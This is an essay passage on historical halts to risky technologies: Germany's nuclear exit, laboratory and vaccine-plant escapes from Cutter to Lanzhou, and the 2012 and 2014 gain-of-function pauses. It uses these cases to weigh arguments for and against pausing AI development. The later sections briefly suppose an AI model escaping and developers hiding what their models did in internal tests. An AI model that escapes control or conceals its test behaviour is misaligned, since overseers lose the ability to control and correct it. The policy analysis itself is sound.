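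In 2022, according to Deschenes, Russia supplied 55 percent of Germany's natural gas imports, 35 percent of its crude oil imports and more than half of its hard coal imports. But West Germany had bought Soviet gas since 1973, and work on the first Nord Stream pipeline from Russia began in 2010, while the government was preparing to extend the reactors' lives. Most of the gas went to factories or was used to heat buildings. Power stations burned only about an eighth of it, so Germany would still have needed most of the gas even if reactors had replaced every gas-fired power station. Loiacono and colleagues also found that gas did not play a dominant role in replacing nuclear power.

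The reactors would still have helped in the crisis. The three that closed on 31 December 2021 could have generated about 32 terawatt-hours in 2022. If all of that had replaced gas-fired power, Germany would have burned 6 or 7 percent less gas. The claim is stronger for coal, since hard coal did replace nuclear power and much of it came from Russia. But Germany could find other suppliers more easily for coal than for gas. So the exit made the crisis somewhat worse, but the dependence had other causes.

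### Belgium, Taiwan and Spain

Other countries decided to leave nuclear power but did not complete the exit, or completed it and then reconsidered. Belgium's parliament voted in 2003 to close each of the country's seven reactors after 40 years of operation. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the government decided to keep the two newest running until 2035, and in May 2025 parliament repealed the phase-out. Five reactors had closed by the end of that year. Taiwan closed the last of its six reactors on 17 May 2025. Three months later, about 74 percent of voters in a referendum supported reopening that plant if the regulator found it safe. Turnout was too low for the result to count, but the state power company has since begun the inspections needed for a restart. Spain had also planned to leave nuclear power, and a representative of its clean energy companies told Heatmap News in 2024 that Germany's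 example was the reason. Conservative parties that favour nuclear power then won the election of November 2026. Like Sweden, these countries changed course when energy became scarce or governments changed, and none did so because anyone had proved reactors safer than before.

### Andreessen and the argument from regret

The best-known version of the argument from regret in the AI debate comes from Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI companies. In June 2023 Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay that describes fear of AI as a moral panic and argues that companies should build it as fast as they can. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* followed in October and made the comparison with reactors. Its target is the precautionary principle, the idea that people should hold back a technology that might do serious harm even before anyone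 has proved the danger. Its argument goes roughly like this:

- P1: People used the precautionary principle to prevent the large-scale use of nuclear power.
- P2: This was "perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in my lifetime".
- P3: AI will save lives, so slowing it down will cost lives.
- Conclusion: Slowing AI down is deeply wrong. The manifesto calls preventable deaths of this kind "a form of murder".

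The manifesto also claims that the precautionary principle was invented to stop nuclear power. Historians usually trace the principle to West German environmental policy of the early 1970s, particularly laws against air pollution. Germany would have closed its coal plants before its nuclear plants if it had applied the principle as strictly to coal as to uranium.

P1 is too simple, because financial problems and weak demand had ended most American reactor orders before Three Mile Island. Germany is a better example because it closed working reactors over safety concerns. P2 exaggerates if it refers to Germany alone, but the cost estimates suggest that closing the reactors early was a mistake.

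CNAS's March 2025 commentary restated the argument but drew a very different lesson from it. CNAS wants early safeguards, whereas Andreessen treats the demand for them as the problem. Both want to avoid a needless stop, so the harm from stopping nuclear power cannot settle their disagreement.

### What would have to be true of AI

For the German costs to carry over to a halt in AI, at least four things would have to be true:

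- Without AI, people would rely on something more dangerous.
- The halt would last long enough for that danger to do much harm.
- The risk that the halt removed would be small.
- Somebody would have measured that risk well enough to know that it was small.

The first condition holds for some uses of AI. If driverless cars kill fewer people per kilometre than human drivers, taking them all off the road after one crash would resemble closing reactors and burning coal instead. The condition holds less clearly for a halt in training more capable models, because existing models would keep running. Andreessen would reply that a halt delays medicines and other inventions. Jarvis and colleagues could estimate the loss from closing reactors because they knew how much electricity the reactors had generated and which power plants could replace them, but nobody has comparable information about future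 inventions.

The second condition depends on the kind of halt. Germany's halt was permanent, and its costs built up year after year. OpenAI's pause in 2026 lasted two weeks. A pause of a few months to rebuild a test environment would cost something, but the German figures are of little use for estimating how much.

The comparison is weakest on the third and fourth conditions. The case against the German exit depends on thousands of reactor-years of experience, and on the fact that even the worst reactor accidents left most of the surrounding country intact. AI has no comparable record, and some researchers think its worst accident could kill everyone. Suppose a one-year pause delayed medicines that would have saved a million lives. With about eight billion people alive, the pause would still prevent more deaths than it caused, on average, if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more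 than 1 in 8,000. Someone who thinks the chance is far smaller than that, or that a pause would not reduce it, can reasonably reject the pause. But they would need to argue for that estimate directly, because the deaths from German coal plants are not evidence for it.

Germany is also weak evidence for the prediction that an AI accident would bring a halt. It closed eight reactors within months in response to an accident abroad, but people there had protested against nuclear power since the 1970s, two parties had already negotiated an exit with the industry, and parliament could restore the 2002 law. Anyone who forecasts that a single AI accident will have the same effect has to say which existing law or agreement a government would fall back on.

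## Laboratory and vaccine-plant escapes, 1955 to 2019

Dangerous microbes have escaped from laboratories and vaccine plants far more often than reactors have melted down. Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, counted 70 reported escapes between 1901 and 2024. The disease reached the wider community in 56 of them, and 29 of the 70 killed at least one person.

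They studied seven well-documented cases in more detail, searching four databases, government reports and news coverage. They drew up a list of 33 features, such as an unusual strain or a false official explanation, and found 13 to 19 of them in each case. They want investigators to use the list to raise the possibility of an escape, not to prove one. This caution is necessary because they did not test the list on outbreaks known to be natural, which might have as many of the features. They did apply it to COVID-19, whose origin scientists still dispute.

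In the accepted manuscript of the review, Dhawan and colleagues reported totals of 1,152,189 cases and 702,267 deaths, which do not appear in the published text. They attributed 99.9 percent of these cases and deaths to "five events", though they listed six. The return of H1N1 influenza in 1977 accounted for more than 700,000 of the deaths, and the other 69 escapes killed at most about 2,300 people in over 120 years. The totals are also inconsistent, because they imply that 61 percent of the people infected died, but the 1977 influenza was usually mild and must have infected many millions.

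The origin of another large outbreak on the list is also doubtful. In 1995 Venezuelan equine encephalitis, a disease that mosquitoes spread among horses and people, infected at least 100,000 people in Venezuela and Colombia and killed about 300. The virus matched a 1963 strain that a local laboratory used in diagnostic tests, which led many investigators to blame an escape. But between 2000 and 2003 the virus turned up again with few new mutations, far from any laboratory that worked with it. The investigators reconsidered, because if the virus can change that slowly in nature, its likeness to an old laboratory strain is weaker evidence of an escape.

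The number of escapes depends heavily on what people report and what they count. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, an earlier catalogue, states that no such list is complete, partly because the cases are self-reported. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* cites 309 infections and escapes from 2000 to 2021, eight of them fatal. That total is so high because it includes staff who infected only themselves. Nobody keeps a worldwide tally of laboratory-years, so there is no accident rate comparable to the one for reactors.

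### The return of H1N1 influenza in 1977

H1N1 influenza disappeared from people in 1957. In May 1977 it reappeared in north-east China, then in the Soviet Union, and soon spread around the world. Its genes closely matched strains from 1949 and 1950. Influenza viruses mutate steadily as they spread, so this one could hardly have been circulating unnoticed for 27 years and had probably been stored in a laboratory freezer.

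How it left the freezer is less clear. Some samples of the virus grew poorly at higher temperatures, a trait that vaccine developers select for when they weaken a live virus. The virus may have escaped during such work, or researchers may have given people a vaccine that wasn't weakened enough. The American virologist Peter Palese has reported, on the word of a Chinese colleague, that the source was a trial in which researchers exposed several thousand military recruits to live virus. If so, the outbreak came from an experiment that went badly wrong rather than from a laboratory escape.

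Chinese and Soviet virologists denied an accident, and Western scientists avoided the subject because they wanted to keep working with them. Dhawan and colleagues treat an accidental release as established and say the theory became widely accepted in 2009 and 2010. But nobody has identified the laboratory, and estimates of the death toll vary widely. Since no government admitted an accident, none stopped any research because of it. The claim that laboratory escapes have killed hundreds of thousands of people depends on this one case.

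### The Cutter polio vaccine, 1955

On 12 April 1955 the American government licensed six companies to make Jonas Salk's polio vaccine, which used poliovirus killed with formaldehyde. Some batches from Cutter Laboratories in California, one of the six, contained live virus. According to Dhawan and colleagues, the virus paralysed 164 people and killed 10, including relatives and neighbours who caught it from vaccinated children.

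The government widened the halt in steps and then lifted it one company at a time, as the Public Health Service's *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955) records:

- 27 April: the surgeon general asked Cutter to recall its vaccine, and within an hour the company had alerted its distributors.
- 30 April: the government stopped approving new batches from any company.
- 7–8 May: the surgeon general recommended that doctors suspend all polio vaccinations while scientists inspected every company's plant.
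- 13–15 May: the government cleared existing vaccine from Parke Davis and then Eli Lilly.
- 27 May: all six companies accepted stricter rules for production and testing.
- 1 June: the government cleared some vaccine from Pitman-Moore and Wyeth.

The full national halt lasted less than a week. At first it looked like an overreaction, because nearly all the evidence pointed to Cutter. Of the about 409,000 people who received Cutter's vaccine, 17 per 100,000 had developed polio within a month, compared with fewer than 1 per 100,000 of those who received the other companies' vaccines. At the end of April, expert advisers had said doctors could reasonably keep using the other vaccines.

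But the inspectors then found a problem that went beyond Cutter. Companies had only had to submit records for batches they wanted to sell. The full records, which included discarded batches, showed that live virus quite often survived the formaldehyde meant to kill it. The Public Health Service also found a possible excess of polio among children who had received Wyeth's vaccine, 11 cases where it expected 2, and Wyeth withdrew the rest of one batch. Dhawan and colleagues now attribute 37 cases to Wyeth. According to Time's *Cutter Verdict*, the final official investigation could not explain exactly what had gone wrong at Cutter, but it blamed "fundamental weaknesses" in the government's own safety tests for missing the live virus.

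The government created a new division to regulate vaccines and stationed a scientist at each of the six companies' plants. The new rules slowed production just as the summer polio season began. By 8 July the government had released only about 1.8 million doses under the new rules, compared with roughly 10 million in the two weeks before the recall. Some children probably caught polio because they had to wait for the vaccine. A permanent halt would have done much more harm, since American polio cases fell from about 29,000 in 1955 to fewer than 6,000 in 1957, largely because of the vaccine.

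Of these cases, Cutter therefore best supports the argument for continuing. Officials had good evidence on both sides of the decision, because a large trial in 1954 had measured how well the vaccine worked and the yearly harm from polio was well known. They also continued only after a pause, which revealed a fault the companies shared.

### Smallpox in Birmingham, 1978

In August 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, caught smallpox. She worked one floor above a laboratory that studied the virus. She died in September, and her mother caught the disease but survived. The last natural case had been in Somalia, ten months before Parker fell ill.

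Smallpox had probably escaped from the same medical school before. In 1966 another photographer there caught a mild form of the disease, which spread to at least 72 other people, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of lab leaks*. In 1973 a laboratory worker in London caught smallpox, and British virologists responded with a safety code that recommended enclosed cabinets for handling the virus.

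A committee under Reginald Shooter investigated Parker's death and reported in December 1978. The government officially published its report, Shooter (1980), *Report of the Investigation into the Cause of the 1978 Birmingham Smallpox*, only in July 1980, after legal obstacles had ended. The committee thought the virus had probably travelled upstairs through a service duct. However, a court later acquitted the university of breaking safety law, and the route remains uncertain.

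Governments had begun to reduce the number of laboratories holding smallpox virus well before Parker's death, though people often credit her death with the decision to confine the virus to two laboratories. In 1975 the World Health Organization (WHO) wrote to 823 virus laboratories to find out which held the virus, and in May 1976 its member states urged laboratories to destroy any stocks they did not need. The campaign found 76 laboratories with the virus, according to the advocacy group Third World Network, and 65 had destroyed or transferred it by November 1978. The Birmingham laboratory was due to give up smallpox work at the end of that year.

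The accident did put pressure on the remaining laboratories that held smallpox virus. WHO held two meetings about them in early 1979, according to *Potential Sources for a Return of Smallpox*, a chapter in its history of the eradication campaign. At the time, eight laboratories in seven countries still had the virus. Most gave up their stocks over the next few years, and since 1983 only one American and one Russian laboratory have officially kept any.

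Even so, nobody banned smallpox research. WHO's advisers concluded in February 1979 that it was justified for at least three more years, because Dutch and Soviet scientists had reported finding viruses very like smallpox in animal tissue. If smallpox could survive in wild animals, it might return to people. The viruses turned out to be contamination from the laboratories' own smallpox stocks. The two chosen centres, in Atlanta and Moscow, stopped research with live virus until they had built and tested more secure laboratories. This took more than three years and delayed the work longer than any meeting did.

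### Anthrax at Sverdlovsk, 1979

A military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, produced anthrax for use as a weapon, although the Soviet Union had signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. In early April 1979 somebody removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and did not replace it. The machines ran for several hours without it and blew anthrax spores over part of the city. At least 66 people died, and some witnesses put the number at about 105.

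The authorities told residents that contaminated meat was the cause. The KGB destroyed most of the hospital records, and officials gave families false death reports. Officers at the plant knew about the accident, but, according to Dhawan and colleagues, nobody told the city government or even the defence ministry in Moscow. Western governments suspected the truth, but the Soviet Union refused to let independent scientists investigate. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992.

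Nobody outside the weapons programme could demand that it stop or set conditions for restarting it. The programme continued, and in the 1980s the Soviet Union moved anthrax production to a new, larger plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan.

Workers at the plant had complained earlier about airborne spores and neglected filters. Their warnings would have helped anyone who ran a similar laboratory, as the memo about Davis-Besse would have helped at Three Mile Island. But the Soviet account blamed contaminated meat, so a laboratory manager abroad who read it would have learned nothing about laboratory safety. During the 1980s, a list of laboratory accidents based on official statements would have left out the deadliest known accidental release of a biological weapon.

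If the people who run a dangerous plant can hide its failures, a short list of known accidents may mean that accidents are rare or that the operators concealed them. This is a problem for any argument that relies on a good safety record. It also applies to AI, because a company may be the only party that knows what its models did during an internal test.

### SARS, 2003 and 2004

The first epidemic of SARS, a severe lung disease caused by a coronavirus, ended in July 2003. Over the next nine months the virus infected six people through laboratories in three places.

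In August 2003 a graduate student in Singapore caught SARS while working with West Nile virus samples that had been contaminated with the SARS virus. Inspectors found faulty equipment and poor record-keeping, and the student had received too little training. In December a military scientist in Taipei caught SARS while hurriedly cleaning up a leaking waste bag without proper protection, then flew to a conference in Singapore. Neither infected anyone else.

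The Beijing escape was worse. Two students at China's National Institute of Virology caught SARS in February 2004, apparently because one of them had not fully killed a virus sample before taking it into the electron microscope room. Two more people at the institute caught the disease over the next two months. One of these, a student who did not work with SARS, infected her mother, who died, and a nurse, who infected five other people. The authorities quarantined at least 747 people and stopped the outbreak at 11 cases. A joint report by WHO and China that spring left out the two February infections, so outsiders at first knew about only two of the four infections at the institute.

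Authorities closed each of the three laboratories while they investigated, but scientists elsewhere went on studying SARS. In response to their accidents, China issued national laboratory safety regulations in late 2004 and Singapore passed a law on dangerous microbes in 2005. The warning from Singapore in 2003 had not been enough to prevent the accidents in Taipei and Beijing.

### Pirbright and Lanzhou

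In 2007, a government-funded research institute and a neighbouring vaccine plant owned by Merial both handled foot-and-mouth virus at Pirbright, in southern England. That summer the virus escaped from a damaged drain between them, and vehicles probably carried contaminated mud to nearby farms. The outbreak infected 278 animals on eight premises and cost about £200 million, and the authorities slaughtered 1,578 animals. The institute and Merial blamed each other. People at the site had known that the drains were in poor condition but had not repaired them.

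Merial stopped production, and the government let it resume only after improvements. In November the government suspended the company's licence after another probable leak, which stayed within the site. The environment ministry, which had both regulated the site and relied on its work, later handed safety inspection to the Health and Safety Executive, the national regulator of workplace safety. Research on foot-and-mouth disease continues at Pirbright. If Britain had closed the site for good, it would have lost much of its ability to diagnose the disease, and the virus would have remained common in other countries.

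The brucellosis outbreak in Lanzhou, in north-west China, infected many more people. Brucellosis is a bacterial disease of livestock that can give people recurring fevers and joint pain for years. AsiaNews (2020) reported that between 24 July and 20 August 2019 a state-owned factory making brucellosis vaccine for animals used expired disinfectant. Bacteria survived in the factory's waste gas, and the wind carried them to a veterinary institute and nearby neighbourhoods.

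State media reported in December 2019 that almost 200 people had tested positive and only one had symptoms, according to DW. By the end of November 2020, 10,528 people had tested positive. One shopkeeper waited nearly six months for a diagnosis and by then had a chronic illness. The authorities revoked the factory's licence to make brucellosis vaccine in January 2020, and compensation was due to begin that October, more than a year after the leak (AFP's *China lab leak infects thousands with bacterial disease* (2020)).

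Other Chinese factories continued to make vaccines, and closing one production line had not corrected bad practice elsewhere. In December 2020, 61 workers at a biological products company in Chongqing tested positive for brucellosis.

### What stopped and what continued

| Escape | What stopped | Who decided | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutter, 1955 | Cutter's vaccine, then briefly all polio vaccination | Surgeon general, by request and recommendation | Plant inspections, then stricter testing |
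| Birmingham, 1978 | The laboratory's smallpox work, then work at most others | Individual governments and laboratories, urged by WHO | Secure new buildings at the two remaining centres |
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Nothing that outsiders could confirm | The Soviet military | None known |
| SARS, 2003–2004 | The three laboratories | National authorities | Varied by laboratory |
| Pirbright, 2007 | Merial's production | Merial, then the British government | Better drains and waste treatment |
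| Lanzhou, 2019 | The factory's brucellosis vaccine | Chinese authorities | None, because the licence was revoked |

Authorities usually stopped a facility, a product or a practice, but allowed the wider field to continue. Six well-known cases can't show how often this happens after the many escapes that nobody has studied. In one later exception, the American government paused funding for a whole class of experiments after errors at its own laboratories in 2014.

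Work with the smallpox virus came closest to a worldwide halt, for reasons that seldom occur together. Only a few dozen laboratories held the virus, and WHO was already persuading them to give it up. Most of them lost very little by doing so, because the disease was gone and doctors no longer needed new treatments. Smallpox vaccine could still be made, since it contains a different virus.

The SARS epidemic had also ended before the escapes, but scientists had a strong reason to continue their research because the virus had come from animals and could return, and there was no vaccine. Smallpox researchers lost that reason once they were confident that no animal carried the disease.

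AI meets only one of these conditions, and only in part. A handful of companies train the most capable models, so governments would have few organisations to supervise. But those companies and their customers would lose a great deal by stopping. Anyone can also copy a published model, whereas WHO could at least ask each laboratory to account for its vials.

### Lessons for the two arguments

P1 of the argument for continuing is that one accident was no good reason to stop virology. The cases support the narrower claim that one accident was often no good reason to stop a whole field permanently. The Cutter case supports this claim well. In the other cases, the field's survival shows mainly that people chose to continue, not whether they had good reason to.

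The repeated escapes also weaken the idea that a field becomes safe by learning from its accidents. Smallpox escaped twice in Birmingham, and SARS escaped in three places within nine months. After Chernobyl, Soviet engineers could modify the remaining RBMK reactors because they shared a known design. Laboratory escapes have had causes as different as a faulty drain in England and expired disinfectant in China, so investigators learn little from one that would help prevent another.

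The damage also depended heavily on which microbe got out. Anthrax and brucellosis rarely spread from person to person, so those outbreaks could not grow into epidemics no matter how badly officials handled them. People with SARS were most infectious after they became obviously ill, which made quarantine effective. The 1977 influenza spread easily, and nobody could contain it. If an AI model escapes and does little harm, its developer should therefore ask whether safeguards limited the damage or the model was unable to do more.

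The argument from equal treatment is stronger for these escapes than for Chernobyl. Its first premise, that the authorities would close a laboratory after a comparable failure, is largely true if "close" means temporarily halting work at the site responsible, but false if "close" means ending the research everywhere. Sverdlovsk shows that the premise may not hold at all when the authority also runs the site.

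Equal treatment for an AI developer would usually mean stopping the work that failed until an outsider had checked the repairs. The Cutter incident also supports a short halt for the developer's competitors, because inspectors found weaknesses in methods that all the vaccine makers used. But in 1955 the American government could withhold approval from every batch of vaccine and send scientists into every plant. An AI regulator would need similar access, including to records of failed tests that companies do not publish.

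## The gain-of-function pauses of 2012 and 2014

In 2012, after two experiments had succeeded, flu researchers paused some of their own work because it might make a virus more dangerous to people. In 2014, the American government stopped funding a wider set of experiments after mistakes with other microbes at government laboratories. Neither pause followed an accident in the experiments concerned.

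### The ferret studies and the voluntary moratorium

H5N1 bird flu has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spreads between people. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, made versions of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which often stand in for people in flu research. The teams hoped to learn whether H5N1 could start a pandemic. Fouchier called the result "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*.

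The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government, first recommended that the journals leave out details that could help someone misuse the work. In March 2012 it instead supported publishing revised versions of both papers in full, voting unanimously for one and 12 to 6 for the other (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*).

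In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause in experiments meant to make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. They defended the research as safe and important, but said that the public debate needed time. They later extended the pause, and it lasted a year. The condition for restarting was vague, and the researchers who had to meet it also judged whether they had. Three of the leading researchers argued that the conditions for resuming "have been met in some countries and are close to being met in others". The United States, one of the countries where they had not yet been met, issued its rules for funding such experiments in February 2013, a month after the pause ended.

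Biologists already had a model for such a pause. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other scientists asked their colleagues to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might spread antibiotic resistance or cause cancer, though no such accident had happened. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume in laboratories whose containment matched the estimated risk. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this agreement into rules for the scientists it funded. The recombinant-DNA moratorium ended with an agreed set of precautions, whereas precautions still varied by country when the 2012 pause ended in 2013.

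### The errors of 2014

In June 2014 staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent live anthrax bacteria, which they believed they had killed, to colleagues who were not equipped to handle live samples. Dozens of workers may have been exposed. In July government scientists found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a cold room on the NIH campus, which was not one of the two sites still allowed to keep the virus. The room belonged to the Food and Drug Administration, according to *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The CDC also disclosed that it had contaminated a sample of mild bird flu with H5N1 and shipped it to another laboratory. Nobody fell ill. The CDC temporarily closed the two laboratories responsible for its errors.

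None of these errors happened in research that made viruses more dangerous, but in its published answers to questions about the funding pause, the U.S. Government (2014) gave them as its reason for reassessing that research. The inference is indirect, since a mistake with anthrax doesn't show how well an altered flu virus would spread. It is still reasonable, because staff at one of the country's best laboratories were wrong about whether a sample was alive, and a flu laboratory could make the same mistake.

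The errors also revived a dispute that had begun in 2011. In the summer of 2014 a group of scientists including Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, called for a halt to the creation of potential pandemic viruses until somebody had measured the risks and compared the experiments with safer ones. Another group, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that scientists could do such work safely and that its benefits were hard to predict. Critics were already organised when the accidents happened, as the anti-nuclear movement was at the time of Three Mile Island.

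### Three years without new funding

On 17 October 2014 the U.S. Government (2014) stopped releasing new money for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals by the respiratory route. The pause did not cover studies of natural strains unless the tests were likely to strengthen them. The government also stopped experiments already under way that it funded through contracts, but only asked scientists with grants or no federal money to stop theirs. Lipsitch called the announcement "really excellent news", according to Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research*.

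NIH first identified 18 projects that the pause might affect, and the number later settled at 21. The head of a funding agency could exempt work that was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security". NIH exempted ten of the 21 under this clause, five on flu and five on MERS, according to *A Federal Ban on Making Lethal Viruses Is Lifted*, a 2017 news report.

The government expected to finish its review and adopt a new policy in less than a year, but it took more than three. It hired Gryphon Scientific to assess the risks and benefits, and received the company's report in April 2016. Gryphon mostly compared altered viruses with natural ones, because records of human error in laboratories were too poor to reliably estimate how often an accident would start an outbreak. It found that many of the alterations would add little to the risk of working with the natural virus,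 but that a few could add a lot. The advisory board reached a similar conclusion that May and recommended extra review for a small subset of experiments.

In January 2017 the White House told departments how to set up such a review, under the name Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO). The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH, set one up that December. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended the pause for its scientists on 19 December. No other department set up a review, so the pause formally remained in force for the rest of the government.

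The experiments could restart once there was a new procedure for officials to examine each one before funding it, even if nobody had shown that the experiments had become safer.

### Four reviews in seven years

P3CO applied to research likely to produce a pathogen both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people. Reviewers from across HHS considered, among other things, whether the pathogen was a credible source of a future pandemic, whether a safer experiment could answer the same question, and whether the benefits justified the risk. According to Epstein, the White House guidance barred an agency from funding a proposal that failed the review. GAO, however, described the reviewers' recommendations as non-binding in practice.

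They had little to review. In seven years they examined four projects:

- Two bird flu projects that the 2014 pause had frozen won approval in 2018, after changes meant to increase the benefits and reduce the risks.
- NIH funded a third flu project, submitted in 2019, only after the researchers had dropped the parts that needed review.
- The fourth, submitted in 2024, did not win approval.

After the exemptions, 11 of the 21 projects halted by the pause should have been waiting for P3CO review, but only two reached it. Some of the others had probably ended or changed, and some may have fallen outside P3CO's definition, which was narrower than the pause's.

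In one survey, 63 of 361 biosafety professionals said their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Epstein suggests that either many of them misunderstood the definition or the review was missing most of the research. GAO's audit makes the second explanation plausible. The agency that wanted to fund a project also decided whether to refer it for review, and HHS had not explained what "reasonably anticipated" meant, even though each decision depended on that phrase.

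Critics wanted stronger oversight than P3CO provided. In *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020) asked the government to publish each review before the work began and to seek a common international approach. The government suspended funding for gain-of-function research again in 2025 and replaced P3CO in 2026.

### A million-fold disagreement about risk

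Both sides in the dispute estimated the risk by multiplying the chance that somebody in the laboratory catches the virus by the chance that the infection then spreads.

The critics began with CDC records from 2004 to 2010, which showed four infections in biosafety level 3 laboratories over 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2 percent a year for each laboratory. They put the chance that such an infection would spread widely at 5 to 60 percent. Multiplying the two gives one pandemic every 800 to 10,000 laboratory-years. Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time for escape*, used a lower infection rate that counted only infections that reached the community, and got about one pandemic every 33,000 laboratory-years. Klotz thought a pandemic could kill 140 million people, so each laboratory would cause an average of about 4,200 deaths a year, nearly all of them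 from one very unlikely pandemic.

Fouchier started from the same CDC records but calculated that an infection would spread beyond a worker in the Rotterdam laboratory less than once in 33 *billion* years, several times the age of the Earth. Klotz's figure is about a million times higher, even though it is for a full pandemic. The reasoning in Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, published in January 2015, consists of a series of reductions:

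| Reason for lowering the risk | Divides it by |
|---|---|
| None of the recorded infections involved a virus | 4 |
| Only ten people have access, against an average of 34 | 3 |
| Sealed cabinets, experienced staff, work in pairs | 10 |
| Vaccination against the virus | 3 |
| Antiviral drugs after a possible exposure | 5 |
| Vaccinated and treated workers give off less virus | 100 |
| Quarantine leaves at most one contact instead of about 100 | 100 |
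| The virus is adapted to ferrets, not people | 2 |

Together, these reductions divide the critics' highest estimate by about 40 million. Several of them are sensible, since the critics' averages don't account for precautions that the Rotterdam laboratory took. But some of the numbers are guesses. Fouchier acknowledged that nobody knew how much the cabinets and training reduced the risk, and assumed a factor of at least ten.

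The multiplication also assumes that one safeguard will still work when another has failed. Drugs and quarantine both depend on somebody noticing the exposure. If one exposure in ten goes unnoticed, the two together divide the risk by about 10 instead of 500, which makes the estimate about 50 times higher. *Assessing and managing the risks of potential pandemic pathogen research* (Rozell, 2015) cites a study that put the chance of an escape going undetected at 5 to 15 percent, so one in ten is not a pessimistic assumption. The CDC's anthrax error was of this kind, because the staff thought the live bacteria they were handling were dead.

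The critics also rejected Fouchier's starting rate, because many of the people in the CDC records had permission to enter a laboratory but may have spent little time there. In *Reply to "Studies on influenza virus transmission between ferrets"* (2015), Lipsitch and Inglesby preferred figures from NIH's own infectious disease laboratories, where three people caught infections in 634,500 hours of level 3 work. That is about 1 percent for each 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work, and some 700 times Fouchier's rate. They added that viruses had infected workers in, or escaped from, high-containment laboratories in several other countries, and that laboratories often fail to report infections.

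Fouchier also argued that ten years of flu transmission studies had produced no recorded infection of a laboratory worker. He said the true death rate from H5N1 was probably far below 60 percent, because doctors never see mild cases. He added that natural flu pandemics had occurred about every 30 years, so the next pandemic was much more likely to be natural than to come from a laboratory. In a later reply to Klotz, Fouchier (2015) objected that most of the safety arguments applied equally to research on natural viruses.

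The value of the experiments depends on whether they would prevent more deaths from natural pandemics than they would cause through accidents, and on whether safer research could do as well. The comparison with nature does not settle this. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, based their case on the second question. They borrowed a principle from the Nuremberg Code, the rules for experiments on people drawn up after the Second World War. Under that principle, an experiment that endangers lives must bring benefits that outweigh the danger and that no safer method could provide.

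The evidence on benefits is also mixed. Of the eight experts interviewed for GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), seven said that such research had advanced scientific knowledge, but only four said that it had helped produce vaccines or treatments for specific viruses. Fouchier's own defence makes the benefits harder to establish, because the less a ferret virus resembles one that could spread among people, the less the experiment can teach about a human pandemic. Fouchier replied that animal studies can still reveal general principles. That is true, but general principles are a more modest benefit than a warning about particular mutations.

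The critics' figures may well be too high for a laboratory as careful as Rotterdam's. Fouchier's figure of one in 33 billion a year is harder to believe, because the chance of an error in his reasoning is far higher than that. Someone who gave Klotz's estimate only a 1 percent chance of being right would still expect about 40 deaths a year from each laboratory. AI companies that multiply the failure rates of several safeguards to show that a model is safe will have the same problem if one hidden fault can defeat more than one safeguard.

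### The comparison with AI

After AI executives called for regulation in September 2026, the medical historian and journalist Mark Honigsbaum (2026) wrote in *Regulate or die!* that warnings about superintelligent AI echo the earlier fears about gain-of-function experiments. The subjects had also begun to overlap. In an open letter, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had described five cases in which researchers used the company's model, Claude, for work on modifying viruses. One case involved making a dangerous bird flu spread more easily between mammals, which was also the aim of the ferret studies.

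Several scientists told reporters or wrote online that Amodei was exaggerating. The virologist Kristian Andersen described many of the examples as basic research with frightening names, and objected to a company deciding which research should go on. Another virologist, Angela Rasmussen, accused AI companies of using imaginary bioweapons to distract people from the safety of their own products. In the essay, Honigsbaum treats the danger as real but possibly overstated. He doesn't judge who is right, but points out that turning a virus design into a weapon still requires a suitable laboratory and people willing to do the work.

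Honigsbaum's comparison is useful because both debates were hard for outsiders to judge, since many of the people best able to assess the risk had a stake in the answer. But in 2012 the virologists paused their work while insisting that it was safe, whereas in 2026 the heads of AI companies warned that their own work was dangerous and mostly continued it.

Rasmussen has since used the comparison to criticize the AI industry. The satirical *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn't Throw Bioweapons* (Rasmussen, 2026) imagines a virology laboratory that behaves like an AI company, and notes that real virologists must follow institutional, local and federal rules. This resembles the argument from equal treatment, though Rasmussen calls for regulation rather than closure. The point about rules is fair, since AI developers have fewer of them. Rasmussen's further claim that virologists are not allowed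 to take catastrophic risks is less well supported, because P3CO, the review meant for the most dangerous experiments, examined only four projects in seven years.

The pauses are some evidence against the prediction of no change. In 2014, a few errors that made nobody ill led the government to stop funding one type of research within four months. But most virology continued, including most work on the three viruses, and so did nearly half of the projects the pause had covered. An AI equivalent would be a halt to one kind of experiment, such as testing models' hacking skills on systems that can reach the internet, while companies continued to train and sell models.

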